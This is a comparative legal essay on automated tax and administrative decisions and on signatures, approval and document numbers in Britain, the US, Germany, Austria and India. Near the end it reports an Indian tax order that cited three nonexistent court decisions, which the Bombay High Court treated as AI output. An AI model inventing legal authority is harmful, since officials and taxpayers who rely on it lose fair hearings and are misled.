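HMRC said in 2019 that the legislation would create no new liabilities and that nothing would change for taxpayers. That is hard to reconcile with Marano's case. On the Upper Tribunal's view of the evidence, the old law would have freed him from the penalties, but section 103 removed that defence three years after HMRC issued the largest of them.

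Before the Act passed, Gordon had accepted that proving compliance was awkward enough to justify a change in the law, but he urged Parliament to apply it only to future notices because of taxpayers' human rights. The case for applying it to past notices is that HMRC had sent them on the same basis for years, and that a taxpayer who knew a return was due lost nothing by the absence of an officer. That is persuasive for a £100 penalty, where officers had very likely chosen the criteria and HMRC could have proved it with some effort. It is less so for a penalty of more than half a million pounds, where HMRC held all the evidence about its own system and did not produce enough of it.

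### Acts that need an officer's judgement

The penalties in *Marano* were percentages fixed by statute, so the courts did not have to consider acts that require an officer's judgement. Section 103 also covers such acts. Its examples include penalty determinations under section 100, the provision in *Khan*, where the amount depends on the officer's opinion.

This can be read in two ways. On the wide reading, an act by HMRC has the same effect as an officer's, so nobody needs to have formed an opinion. On the narrow reading, HMRC takes on the power with its conditions, and people there must still exercise the judgement, if only by adopting a general policy. The scale of £250, £500 and £1,000 in *Expion* would probably satisfy the narrow reading, but a model that weighed each company's conduct and picked a figure below £3,000 would not.

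Some passages in *Marano* support the narrow reading. HMRC's barrister accepted in the Upper Tribunal that HMRC could not act without any human involvement, and said that section 103 "does away with the need to prove that a human was involved". Lady Justice Asplin wrote that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". But she did not define artificial intelligence, and her remark would not bind a later court because the result did not depend on it. She also said that the court was not deciding whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement.

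Even if the narrow reading is right, it would be difficult to enforce. The Upper Tribunal said that taxpayers may still argue that a notice is invalid for some other reason. But HMRC no longer has to begin by proving that an officer was involved, so a taxpayer who suspects that a model chose the penalty would have to raise the point without knowing how HMRC's system works.

An appeal on the merits gives better protection. Schedule 55 allows a reduction for "special circumstances", and the First-tier Tribunal had refused to count Marano's early payment as such a circumstance. The Upper Tribunal held that this was an error and sent the case back for a new panel to consider the payment, the early disclosure and the size of the penalty. The panel would therefore weigh facts that the automatic calculation had left out, but only because Marano appealed, and six years after the penalties arrived.

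### The American approval rule and its exemption

In the United States, the dispute is about internal approval. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code bars a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. Congress worried that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agents might threaten unjustified penalties to push taxpayers into settling. The rule exempts certain additions to tax, such as those for filing or paying late, and "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

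The Tax Court interpreted those last words in *Walquist v Commissioner* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist of Minnesota reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a tax protester's deduction with no basis in law. The opinion, reprinted by Tax Notes as *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019), describes how IRS software handled the return. The software found the discrepancy by matching documents, calculated $13,832 of unpaid tax, added a 20% penalty of $2,766.40, and sent a letter proposing both amounts. When the couple did not reply within about a month, it sent a formal notice of deficiency, which lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court. No IRS examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

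Judge Albert Lauber held that the exemption applied. A formula determined both whether the penalty was due and how much it was, as with the late-filing additions that Congress had exempted in the same subsection. A penalty that no person had reviewed could hardly be a "bargaining chip". He found it difficult to imagine a penalty that would count as automatically calculated if this one did not.

The Walquists represented themselves, refused to prepare for trial and did not attend it, and the court fined them a further $12,500 for frivolous arguments. *Automatically Generated Penalties Do not Require Managerial Approval* (Tax Notes, 2019) calls it unfortunate that nobody properly argued the other side, but says the result would almost certainly have been the same. Two years later Anna Walton, who had three lawyers, also lost (Tax Notes, *Individual Liable for Penalty; Supervisory Approval Not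 Required*, 2021).

The Treasury and the IRS issued final regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), in December 2024. They apply to penalties assessed (formally recorded as owed) from 23 December 2024. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It no longer counts as automatically calculated if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the next formal step.

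Where approval is necessary, the regulations accept any writing, including an electronic one, if the circumstances show that the supervisor meant it as approval. Some commenters wanted a digital signature with a software-generated timestamp. Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025) explains that they were concerned about backdating, which had come up in a recent case. The IRS called timestamps a possible best practice but declined to require them. It cited one decision that accepted a stamp, and another that refused to let a taxpayer cross-examine the agent and supervisor because the written approval was already in the record. American courts therefore look for written approval without examining the supervisor's thinking, whereas the Australian judges in *Pintarich* also considered the official's mental process.

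### One penalty by each route

Suppose Ruth Bell's return shows tax of $9,000. A client has reported payments to her that are missing from the return, and with those payments her tax would be $17,000, so the understatement is $8,000. The penalty applies if the understatement is more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. Since 10% of $17,000 is $1,700, the threshold is $5,000 and Bell is over it. The penalty is 20% of $8,000, or $1,600.

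If the IRS's matching program finds the discrepancy, it sends Bell a notice proposing $8,000 of tax and the $1,600 penalty, and gives her 30 days to respond. If she does nothing, the program issues the notice of deficiency, and nobody has to approve the penalty.

If a revenue agent finds the same discrepancy in an audit, the agent's supervisor must approve the same $1,600 penalty. Without that approval, Bell owes the $8,000 but not the penalty. In one of the regulations' examples, the supervisor's approval is still in time even though the taxpayer has already agreed to the penalty and signed the report. The Tax Court had generally required approval earlier, before the IRS formally told the taxpayer about the penalty.

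| What happens | Must a supervisor approve? | Penalty if nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bell ignores the computer's notice | No | $1,600 |
| Bell replies only to ask for more time | No | $1,600 |
| Bell disputes the tax and an employee considers her letter in time | Yes | $0 |
| Bell disputes the tax and nobody considers her letter in time | No | $1,600 |
| An agent proposes the penalty in an audit | Yes | $0 |

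Suppose the client reported one payment twice, and Bell's true understatement is $4,800. That is below the threshold, so she should pay no penalty. The program would still charge her $1,600, calculated correctly from the client's mistaken report.

### Whether arithmetic needs approval

The obvious objection to the exemption is that it requires the least approval where people are least involved. A second person must approve Bell's penalty if an agent has considered it, but if no agent has, no one needs to consider it at all.

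The reply is that multiplying by 20% needs no approval, and that Congress was trying to control agents' bargaining, which a program applying a formula doesn't do. This answers the objection about bargaining and multiplication, but the Senate report behind the law also said that penalties should be imposed only "where appropriate", and that depends on more than the formula. The information from third parties may be wrong, or the taxpayer may have had reasonable cause for the mistake, which is a defence. In *Walquist*, the program multiplied correctly, but the IRS later conceded part of the tax, which reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty by $322.40 to $2,444.

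A supervisor's approval would probably not have helped much with this, because a supervisor looking at the same figures as the program would usually approve them, much as the officers at Revenue NSW released files when the lights were green. Errors like the one in Bell's case come to light when somebody reads the taxpayer's explanation, and the regulations require approval again at that point. The rule is therefore better for people who reply than the objection suggests.

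It does little for people who never open the letter or don't understand it. It may also fail people who do reply, because the exemption ends only if an employee considers the response. One commenter warned that the IRS could ignore a reply and keep the exemption. The IRS answered that its policy is to consider such evidence fully and fairly, and that if nobody did, there would be no individual whose supervisor could approve the penalty. The second point is weak, because the commenter was complaining that no individual would be involved.

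Approving the program would be more useful than approving each result. HMRC's officers did something like this when they set the criteria for issuing notices to file and checked 200 cases by hand. Neither section 103 nor section 6751(b) requires such a check.

The reply about arithmetic also applies only when the penalty is a matter of arithmetic. Judge Lauber relied on the penalty being determined by a formula, but the regulations' definition requires only that a program generate a notice proposing a penalty. Commenters complained that this would cover penalties that should never be exempt, and the IRS answered that whether to automate a particular penalty was outside the scope of the regulations. If a generative AI system read a return and issued a notice alleging negligence, the notice would fit the definition, although negligence is a judgement about a person's conduct. But the statute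 uses the word "calculated", and a court could hold that a model's assessment of a taxpayer's carefulness is not a calculation.

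## Administrative decisions without a signature in Germany and Austria

Under section 103, HMRC only has to show that a penalty notice came from HMRC. German law has treated computer-printed decisions in much the same way since 1977. In Austria, if no official approved a decision, the letter announcing it generally has no legal effect, even if it looks correct. In 2026 the Austrian parliament passed a law exempting fully automated decisions from this rule.

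### Germany: the authority must be recognisable

Section 37(3) of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires a written or electronic administrative decision to identify the issuing authority and carry the signature or printed name of the authority's head, a deputy or another authorised person. Under section 37(5), a written decision issued with the help of automatic equipment may omit both the signature and the printed name, but it must still identify the authority.

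Under section 44, a written or electronic decision is void if it doesn't reveal the issuing authority. The section has no such rule for a missing signature. Even where the law required one, the recipient can't have the decision annulled on that ground alone if the omission obviously made no difference to the outcome. The difference makes sense for recipients, who need to know the authority to object or sue but don't need to know the official's name.

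The Act also relaxes two other duties for decisions made with automatic equipment. An authority must normally hear people before it interferes with their rights, but section 28 lets it skip the hearing. It must normally give reasons for a written decision, but section 39 lets it omit them if the circumstances of the case don't require them. The signature is probably the least important of the three safeguards. If someone had asked Anna Hale about her £16,400 before refusing her claim, they would have found the swapped digits. A signature would only have told her whom to complain to. Section 24 partly compensates by requiring an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would have missed.

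Section 37(5) covers only the form of the letter when an official decides and a computer prints the result. Section 35a, in force since 2017, covers decisions made entirely by a machine. It allows them only if a legal provision permits full automation, as the broadcasting fee treaty between the German states has done since June 2020, and if the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means that the law lets the authority choose between outcomes. A margin of assessment means that the authority has the last word on how a vague standard applies, as with an exam grade.

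These sections do not require the authority to tell the recipient which kind of decision a letter contains. A decision automated without the legal basis that section 35a requires is unlawful but probably not void, because apart from the listed cases a defect has to be both serious and obvious, and this one is not visible. The recipient has to challenge the decision, generally within a month, or it becomes binding.

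### Whether to automate discretion

German lawyers disagree about whether section 35a should also cover discretionary decisions. Those in favour can point out that officials exercising discretion usually follow internal guidelines, and that the constitutional duty of equal treatment generally obliges them to keep to their own practice. A program could apply the same guidelines, perhaps more consistently.

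Unusual cases make discretionary decisions hard to automate. An official with discretion must consider whether there is a reason to depart from the guidelines, and German law treats a failure to do so as an error in itself. A rule-based program makes only the exceptions that someone foresaw. The German tax and social security codes don't mention discretion and instead allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. But the cases that need an official still have to be identified, and in a procedure with millions of cases, software will usually do that too.

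Parliament amended the Act in July 2026, mostly on electronic communication, but left section 35a unchanged (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026)). A decision that needs the strict electronic form must carry either a person's qualified signature or the authority's qualified seal. "Qualified" is the highest grade under EU rules. The seal names no individual, so the electronic rules also treat identifying the authority as more important than identifying the official.

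### Austria: a flawless copy of nothing

Section 18 of the Austrian General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) separates approving a decision from issuing it. Under paragraph 3, an official must approve every written decision internally, either by signing it or, for an electronic file, through a procedure that proves who approved it and that the text is authentic. Under paragraph 4, the copy sent to the recipient can carry an official's signature, the office's certification, or an Amtssignatur. The Amtssignatur (literally "official signature") works as an electronic seal and remains visible on a printout.

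Suppose a district office is considering Eva Leitner's application for a resident's parking permit. An official has saved a draft refusal but wants to check her new address before issuing it. Overnight, the software sends the draft by mistake. The letter names the office, gives a date and reasons, and has a valid Amtssignatur.

1. The copy meets the requirements of paragraph 4, and Leitner has no reason to doubt it.
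2. The Amtssignatur proves that the letter came from the office. It doesn't prove that an official approved the refusal, because the system can attach it to any document.
3. The file contains no approval under paragraph 3.
4. Without approval, no decision has come into being. The letter is a copy of a decision that doesn't exist, and a perfect copy can't supply the missing original.
5. The time limit for an appeal therefore never starts. If Leitner appeals anyway, the court has to reject the appeal as inadmissible, because there is nothing to annul. Her application is still pending, and the office still owes her an answer.

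The fourth step is settled law. The notes to the Austrian government's 2026 bill (Österreichisches Parlament, *Erläuterungen*) cite rulings from 2014, 2020, 2023 and 19 February 2025 by the Administrative Court, the highest court for such cases. They also specify that "official" here means a human being, and that the rule applies even to decisions a machine produces in large numbers.

This is stricter than German law, and it protects Leitner from a refusal that nobody considered. But if the software had sent out a draft granting the permit, she would have no permit, even if she had sold her garage in the meantime. Pintarich would probably have lost in Austria too, for much the same reason as in Australia. As in that case, the authority holds the evidence, so Leitner would have to inspect the file to find out whether anyone had approved her permit.

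In 2019 and 2023 the Administrative Court held that a printout of a document with an Amtssignatur need not carry the approving official's name, so the recipient may not know whose approval to look for. The government thinks the court misread paragraph 4 but supports the result, so the bill writes it into the statute. Disputes about the paragraph continue, and the court ruled on it and on the Amtssignatur twice in the summer of 2026 (JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/12 Ra 2026/15/0042* (2026) and JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2026/7/2 Ra 2026/15/0087* (2026)).

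A judgment of an administrative court must still show who decided the case, because the parties have a constitutional right to the judge assigned to it under the court's allocation rules. People applying to an authority, for example for a parking permit, have no such right to a particular official.

### What the Austrian constitution requires

The rule that a person must approve each decision comes from the AVG, an ordinary statute. Austria's Constitutional Court has long held that the constitution requires less, and the 2026 bill depends on two of the court's rulings.

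In 1980 the court considered when a computer-produced decision can be traced to the will of the authority. The responsible official can approve the printout, or the authority can approve a program that leaves the computer's operators no room to decide anything. Operators may enter data during the process, as long as the rules fully determine what they enter.

The 1987 ruling upheld statutes that allowed "computer decisions". The court held that the constitution requires a decision to identify an authority and that this authority must really have caused it. The constitution does not require a signature, a recognisable official, or even that the decision go back to what happened in a particular person's mind. The court said it would be unconstitutional, for example, for another body to generate and issue a decision in an authority's name without the authority having caused it. Because the authority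 has to answer for the result, it must have a determining influence over the automated process.

In 2006 the Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to tax decisions. It accepted that the competent authority need not write the software itself. A contractor may enter the data and control the program on the authority's behalf.

The constitutional test is therefore stricter than the German rule but less strict than section 18(3). A letterhead isn't enough, because the authority named on it must control what goes out. But the authority can exercise that control in advance, for all cases at once, much as HMRC's officers did when they set the criteria for notices to file.

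### The new section 18a

The bill (Österreichisches Parlament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*) adds a section 18a to the AVG, under which decisions need no approval by a person. The government's reason is that full automation could save a great deal of work but section 18(3) rules it out. A few special statutes, such as the one on the broadcasting levy, already allow it in their own field. The impact assessment by the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt), *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026), gives no estimate of the savings because the Chancellery could not produce a valid one.

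In the text that the government tabled in June 2026, an authority has to meet the following conditions:

- A regulation by the highest authority in the field, or failing that by the authority itself, must list the type of case. Cases must be suitable, given their facts, their legal questions and the state of the technology. Appeals and other review proceedings are excluded.
- The authority must have a determining influence on the process. This requires a system that it can sufficiently understand, a documented test phase before use, the ability to intervene, and continuing checks.
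- It must publish on its website which types of case it automates. Only proceedings that begin after publication qualify.
- Each copy must bear an Amtssignatur, the authority's name, the date and a notice that the decision is fully automated.

The Austrian government adopts the view of several Austrian scholars that an authority can automate discretionary decisions if it settles in advance, for instance in a regulation or internal decree, how it will use its discretion. The German section 35a, by contrast, does not allow discretionary decisions to be automated.

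A decision counts as fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. This holds even if officials do spot checks or type in the data at the start. If an official thoroughly checks a software-generated draft and adopts it by an act of will, the decision stays under section 18(3). If an official clicks "approve" without reading the draft, the decision appears to be fully automated under the government's definition, so without a regulation that covers it the letter could be a non-decision.

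Recipients of an automated decision have an unusually strong remedy. They can file an objection, called a Vorstellung, within two weeks without giving reasons. The decision then lapses at once, even if it was lawful, and a human official must decide the case again. This also helps the law satisfy EU data protection rules on automated decisions. But someone who applied for €1,200 and received €900 loses the €900 by objecting, at least until the official decides, and nothing in the tabled text prevents the official from awarding less.

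Once an objection is no longer possible, the authority or its supervising authority can also cancel or change the decision within two months of issuing it, without having to show that it was unlawful. The government compares this power to an emergency brake for a suspected software error that may have affected thousands of cases. If Leitner receives an automated permit on 2 March, she can object until 16 March. After that, the office can cancel the permit until 2 May, although it must interfere with acquired rights as little as possible. An official must make any replacement decision.

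The consequences depend on which condition the authority failed to meet. If no regulation or other legal provision covers the case, or the Amtssignatur is missing, there is no decision, as under the old rule. If the authority skipped the test phase, the checks or the publication, the decision is unlawful but exists, and it can become final if nobody objects. The recipient can check for an Amtssignatur and look up the regulation, but has no easy way to find out whether anyone tested the system.

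The notes also promise a summary of each automated decision in simple language, as an annex. The tabled text contains no such duty.

### Approving a program and approving a model

Section 18a does not mention AI, but the government discusses it at some length in the notes. For rule-based systems, the government relies on the courts' existing reasoning that the head of the authority can approve the program once and that this approval covers every result.

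The government accepts that this reasoning does not simply carry over to systems based on machine learning. It may be impossible to follow or exactly predict how such a system reaches a result, and irrelevant or discriminatory factors may influence the result unnoticed. The authority must therefore also be able to trace the training data, and it can't know that the results follow the law until it has completed a documented test phase. Generally, the system must not keep changing by itself, and any adaptation, for example to a new court ruling, needs fresh approval and another test.

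The government also concedes that it could not require full traceability, because that would in practice rule out machine learning. Instead, the authority needs enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results. This is considerably less than the Constitutional Court had before it in 1980. If a model agrees with careful officials in 99 of 100 test cases and the authority then issues 50,000 decisions, it can expect about 500 that those officials would not have approved, and it won't know which ones. The authority has approved an error rate, not each of the 50,000 results. The Constitutional Court would have to decide whether that is still a "determining influence", because its existing rulings don't answer the question.

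### Objections and passage

The first draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". In the consultation, the Austrian bar association ÖRAK argued that a human must bear final responsibility, even if nobody has to approve each decision. The digital rights group epicenter.works objected that the draft did not deal adequately with language models, which invent facts, can't be fully explained and may be biased. In an open letter, it accepted automation for clearly defined, rule-based, low-risk mass procedures. Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports victims of discrimination, wanted the law to make clear whether it covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

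Supporters described limited uses for the law. Jochen Danninger of the Economic Chamber expected it to serve mainly simple, standardised procedures (APA-OTS's *WKÖ-Danninger* (2026)). In the lower house, the government's examples were fee notices and general subsidies, and the Social Democrat Muna Duzdar said the point was not to have AI process the facts of a case independently (APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026)). Section 18a as tabled contains no such limit. The independent member Veit Dengler criticised this omission and wanted automation separated from generative AI. The Green member Süleyman Zorba complained that the authorities, not parliament, would choose where to automate, and that the two-month brake undermined legal certainty.

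At the committee stage, the opposition asked for changes but did not reject the bill in principle (APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026)). The lower house passed it on 23 September 2026 and the upper house approved it on 8 October, both times against the opposition parties (APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026)). Under the tabled text, it takes effect at the end of the day the law gazette publishes it. Authorities will still need a legal basis for each type of case, a tested system and a public notice before they can use it.

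### What each system can't do without

| What is missing | Germany | Austria, ordinary decision | Austria, section 18a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of which authority issued it | Void | No decision | No decision without an Amtssignatur |
| An official's signature or name | Harmless if issued with automatic equipment | Harmless if the copy bears an Amtssignatur | Harmless |
| A person's approval of the individual case | Unlawful without a legal basis for automation, but probably not void | No decision | Harmless if a regulation or statute covers the case |

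German law always requires a decision to identify the issuing authority. Austrian law has also required an act of will by a person, which section 18a replaces with the authority's control over its system. An Austrian automated decision, with a seal-like mark and no approving official, will look much like a German one. It will be more transparent, because it must state that it is automated, and easier to undo. But the German ban on automating discretion is clearer than the Austrian test of suitability, which lets the authority judge whether its own cases are simple enough.

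The bar association's complaint about responsibility applies to both countries. Public bodies in Germany and Austria generally have to pay for damage that their officials cause through unlawful and culpable conduct. An Austrian claimant doesn't have to name the official, but someone must still have been at fault. For an ordinary decision, that can be the person who approved it. If the decision was fully automated, the claimant has to look for fault among the people who chose, tested or monitored the system, whose names are not in the letter.

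## Unsigned and unnumbered tax orders in India

Several Indian High Courts have quashed tax orders because they were unsigned, although officers had issued them through a government portal that they enter with a personal digital key. In Germany, by contrast, an authority can omit the signature from a decision that a computer helped to produce. Indian courts have also cancelled income tax orders that lacked a serial number, and in 2026 Parliament passed a law to validate some of them. One High Court's rulings do not bind another, so the same defect can invalidate an order in one state but not in another.

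### Orders from the GST portal

Indian businesses pay goods and services tax (GST), a form of value-added tax. An officer who thinks a business has paid too little first issues a show-cause notice, which invites the business to explain itself, and then makes an order. The officer uploads a summary of each to the GST portal, using Form DRC-01 for the notice and Form DRC-07 for the order. Many of the documents businesses downloaded gave an officer's name and title but no signature.

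In February 2023 the Andhra Pradesh High Court held in *A.V. Bhanoji Row* that an assessment order must have the assessing officer's signature. That November, in *SRK Enterprises*, the same court quashed another unsigned order as "no order in the eyes of law" (quoted in Taxo, *Unsigned order is no order in the eyes of law*). The tax department had relied on section 160 of the Central Goods and Services Tax Act 2017, which excuses mistakes, defects and omissions in a document that is in substance what the Act requires (EY, *HC holds unsigned order is not a valid order*, 2023). The court held that section 160 does not cover a missing signature and that uploading the order did not cure the defect.

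The Telangana High Court reached the same result in *Silver Oak Villas* in March 2024. Taxo's *Order lacks legal validity and not considered as order* (2024) explains that the court relied on Rule 26(3) of the rules made under the Act. The rule requires officers to authenticate notices, certificates and orders with a digital or electronic signature, but it covers only documents issued under its own chapter, on registering businesses for the tax. *Silver Oak Villas* was about a tax assessment.

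### Why the log-in was not enough in Telangana

The state's lawyers relied on this gap a year later in *Bigleap Technologies and Solutions Pvt. Ltd. v. The State of Telangana* (2025), where the Telangana High Court considered more than 150 petitions together. They admitted that none of the notices and orders had a signature, but argued that Rule 26(3) did not apply and that the Act's sections on tax demands don't mention signatures.

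The judges agreed about Rule 26(3) but found the signature requirement in Rule 142 and its forms. Rule 142 obliges officers to use Forms DRC-01 and DRC-07, each of which has a space for the officer's signature above the name and title. A related form, DRC-01B, carries a printed statement that it is system-generated and needs no signature. The drafters of the forms therefore knew how to waive a signature and did not do so for DRC-01 and DRC-07.

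The state's best argument was that a document on the portal must have come from the officer whose account produced it, because officers can log in only with their digital signatures. GSTN, the company that runs the portal, had explained this in a September 2024 advisory. The judges asked repeatedly what legal force the advisory had, and the state's lawyer couldn't point to any. The judges also noticed that the advisory itself listed issuing notices and orders among the steps that officers must authenticate with a digital signature.

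Section 160 did not validate the documents because it protects only those that conform "in substance and effect" to the Act's requirements, and the judges had just held that a signature was one of those requirements. On this reading it is hard to think of an omission the section would excuse, since every omission leaves out something the law required. The words "in substance and effect" suggest a looser test. The state also had a fair point that the name, title and tax office on each document left little doubt about its source.

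The taxpayers could still object even though they had replied to the notices. The judges quoted a 1966 Calcutta ruling that described an unsigned tax notice as having "a body but without a soul" and held that a taxpayer cannot waive the defect.

The court set aside every notice and order but allowed the officers to issue new ones, and it ruled that the time limits would not stop them. It did not decide whether any of the businesses owed the tax. The ruling helped businesses that had overlooked the first notice on the portal, because they would get another chance to reply, but those that had already put their whole case gained little except delay.

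### Why it was enough in Delhi

Eight months later, in *Swarn Cosmetics (India) v. Union of India* (2025), the Delhi High Court accepted the argument about the portal. It had asked the department to explain its process. An officer logs in with a digital key and then enters a one-time code sent to their registered mobile phone. Only then can the officer generate the notice or order, which the system stores with the officer's digital signature. The PDF that the taxpayer downloads may not show that signature.

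The court concluded that nobody could dispute the authenticity of such an order "unless there is a misuse of the digital key". It left the company to pursue an ordinary appeal.

The Delhi judgment, *Swarn Cosmetics*, is short and doesn't discuss the signature space on the forms, which decided *Bigleap*. *Bigleap* is the stronger reading of the rules, but *Swarn Cosmetics* gives a better account of the evidence, since a key plus a one-time code is harder to imitate than a scrawl or a rubber stamp. Its exception for misuse is weak, because a taxpayer who has only the PDF can't tell whether an officer lent the key to a clerk. The portal could remove most of the disagreement by printing the signature it already stores on the PDF.

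Neither court's test shows whether the officer considered the case. An officer who logs in, enters the code and releases forty drafts in a minute would pass the Delhi court's test, and would also pass the Telangana court's if the portal put a signature on each draft.

The Telangana High Court has not treated unsigned orders as entirely void. In *Citadel Homes Pvt. Ltd. v. Assistant Commissioner (ST)* (2026), the company challenged an unsigned order from July 2023. Its registration had ended in 2018 after a merger, and it said it had learned of the order only in October 2025, from an email about arrears. The state objected to the delay, and the company's lawyer asked for permission to go to the appeal authority instead. The judges agreed without ruling on the signature. The company had two weeks to appeal, had to pay a deposit, and still had to persuade the authority to excuse the delay.

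The law remains unsettled. By February 2026 the Telangana High Court had more than 50 further petitions in a single batch and had added GSTN as a party (*Lakshmi Enterprises v. The State Tax Officer (GST)* (2026)). Officials have also demonstrated the portal live to the judges, according to Telangana Today's *GST officials demonstrate portal before Telangana HC amid notice validity row*. TaxGuru reports that the Andhra Pradesh High Court was still applying *Bhanoji Row* to unsigned portal orders in June 2026, but in another case that year the same court accepted the portal's digital system as adequate authentication (A2Z Taxcorp's *Andhra High Court upholds GST order despite missing DIN on physical copy*).

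### The Document Identification Number

That last case also concerned a missing identification number. Since 1 October 2019, Indian income tax officers have had to put a computer-generated Document Identification Number (DIN) on nearly all notices, orders and letters. The Central Board of Direct Taxes (CBDT) introduced the requirement in Circular 19/2019 to create an audit trail. Officers could issue documents manually, without a DIN, only in exceptional circumstances and with approval (TaxTMI). The circular treated any other document without a DIN as invalid and never issued (ABCAUS).

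The board had therefore made its officers' defective orders void, and the courts enforced that rule. In the leading case, *Brandix Mauritius Holdings*, the tax tribunal quashed an assessment order that had no DIN, issued on 15 October 2019, two weeks after the requirement began. On 20 March 2023 the Delhi High Court dismissed the department's appeal because the circular bound the officer (see the Bombay Chartered Accountant Journal's *Document Identification Number (DIN)*). The department had argued that the omission was a mere mistake, which section 292B of the Income-tax Act would excuse much as section 160 does for GST. The court disagreed, because an order outside the audit trail defeated the purpose of the circular (itatonline's *CIT (IT) v. Brandix Mauritius Holdings Ltd*).

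The Supreme Court suspended the *Brandix* ruling on 3 January 2024 while it considered the department's appeal. The Delhi High Court then admitted other appeals on the same question. A separate circular requires GST officers to use DINs. The Andhra Pradesh High Court set aside a GST notice and order without DINs, but the Supreme Court suspended that judgment too, on 13 October 2025 (A2Z Taxcorp's *SC to decide fate of Notices and Orders under GST without DIN*).

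Parliament changed the law for income tax through the Finance Act 2026. While the bill was pending, the CBDT told its lawyers to seek adjournments in cases the bill would affect (JurisHour). Under the new section 292BA, no assessment is invalid because of a mistake, defect or omission in quoting the DIN, "if the assessment order is referenced by such number in any manner" (ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute). The section applies despite any court judgment and, unlike Britain's section 103, has no exception for taxpayers who had already won.

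According to the government's memorandum, the change applies retrospectively from 1 October 2019. SCC Online's *Non-Quoting of DIN India* pointed out that the bill itself did not state this date, but JurisHour describes the enacted section as retrospective to that date.

It is also unclear which defects the section cures. According to Taxscan's *Why income tax notices now harder to challenge on technical grounds*, it covers an order whose number appears in the wrong place, but not an order that never had one. The wording supports this, since an order can't be "referenced by" a number that nobody generated. On that reading, the section would not validate the order in *Brandix*, where the department's excuse was that it had failed to generate a DIN. SCC Online raises harder cases, such as a number that appears only in an earlier notice or in a letter sent after the order.

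The board replaced the 2019 circular on 31 March 2026. CBDT's *Referencing by Document Identification Number (DIN)* (2026) allows the DIN to appear in a separate document or in the covering email. Officers may issue a document without a DIN in some cases, such as during a technical fault or when working away from the office, but the document must state the reason. A senior official must then approve the exception within 15 days. A recipient can therefore hold a document that is valid for now, before anyone has approved the reason for omitting its number.

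### What a signature proves and what a number proves

A signature is evidence that a person adopted the order, whereas a DIN is evidence that the department's system recorded it. Suppose Kavita Deshmukh, an income tax officer in Pune, studies a file, decides the case, signs the order on paper and hands it over without entering it in the system. She considered the case herself and can answer for the order. But the department may not know the order exists, and nobody can easily check whether she signed it on the date it bears or three months later, after the deadline.

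Eva Leitner's refusal in Austria has the opposite defect, because the software sent a draft by mistake and no one had made the decision. A DIN would have let her trace the letter and stopped the office from denying that it sent it, but it would not have fixed that defect.

Signatures and numbers therefore guard against different kinds of misconduct. A number makes it hard for an officer to issue an unrecorded order or backdate one, and for a fraudster to pass off a forged demand as genuine. It doesn't identify anyone who exercised judgement, so it resembles an electronic seal more than a signature. The GST portal's log-in falls between a number and a signature, because it ties a recorded act to one officer's credentials. It is stronger evidence of who acted than a DIN alone, but it doesn't show that the officer read the order.

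### An order that relied on invented cases

In *KMG Wires*, decided on 6 October 2025, the Bombay High Court considered the reasoning of an income tax order, not its form. KMG Wires had declared income of 30.9 million rupees, but in March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles assessments online so that officer and taxpayer never meet, assessed its income at 279.1 million (ThePrint).

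itatonline's *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025) sets out two main faults in the order. The officer disallowed certain purchases, saying the supplier had not answered an official enquiry, but the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents confirming the sale. The officer also added unsecured loans to the company's income without showing any calculation or first asking the company to explain. In support, the officer cited three court decisions that, in the judges' words, "do not exist at all" (Bar &amp; Bench).

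The department admitted that the officer had overlooked the supplier's reply and that the decisions cited did not exist. The judges treated the citations as AI output. They said that officials who decide people's rights must check AI results before using them. An officer who cites a decision also has to show where it came from (Supreme Today).

The court quashed the assessment, the demand for payment and the notice proposing a penalty, because the company had not had a fair hearing. The officer had to start again with a new show-cause notice and give the company at least seven days to answer any judgments cited against it (LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment*). Taxscan's *Complete breach of natural justice* adds that the officer had to hold a hearing and give a reasoned decision by 31 December 2025, and that the judges took no view on the tax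 itself.

As in *Bigleap*, the tax authority was free to reach the same result again. The officers in *Bigleap* could comply by signing what they had already written, but the officer in *KMG Wires* had to read the supplier's reply and find real legal authority for taxing the loans. A signature could not have prevented either fault. It would have made the officer answerable for the three citations without showing that the officer had looked them up.

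The seven-day rule is probably the most useful part of the remedy, because it shows the citations to the taxpayer, who has a strong motive to check them. But it depends on the taxpayer having a lawyer or the time to search, and a small trader might well assume that the cases a tax officer cites are real.

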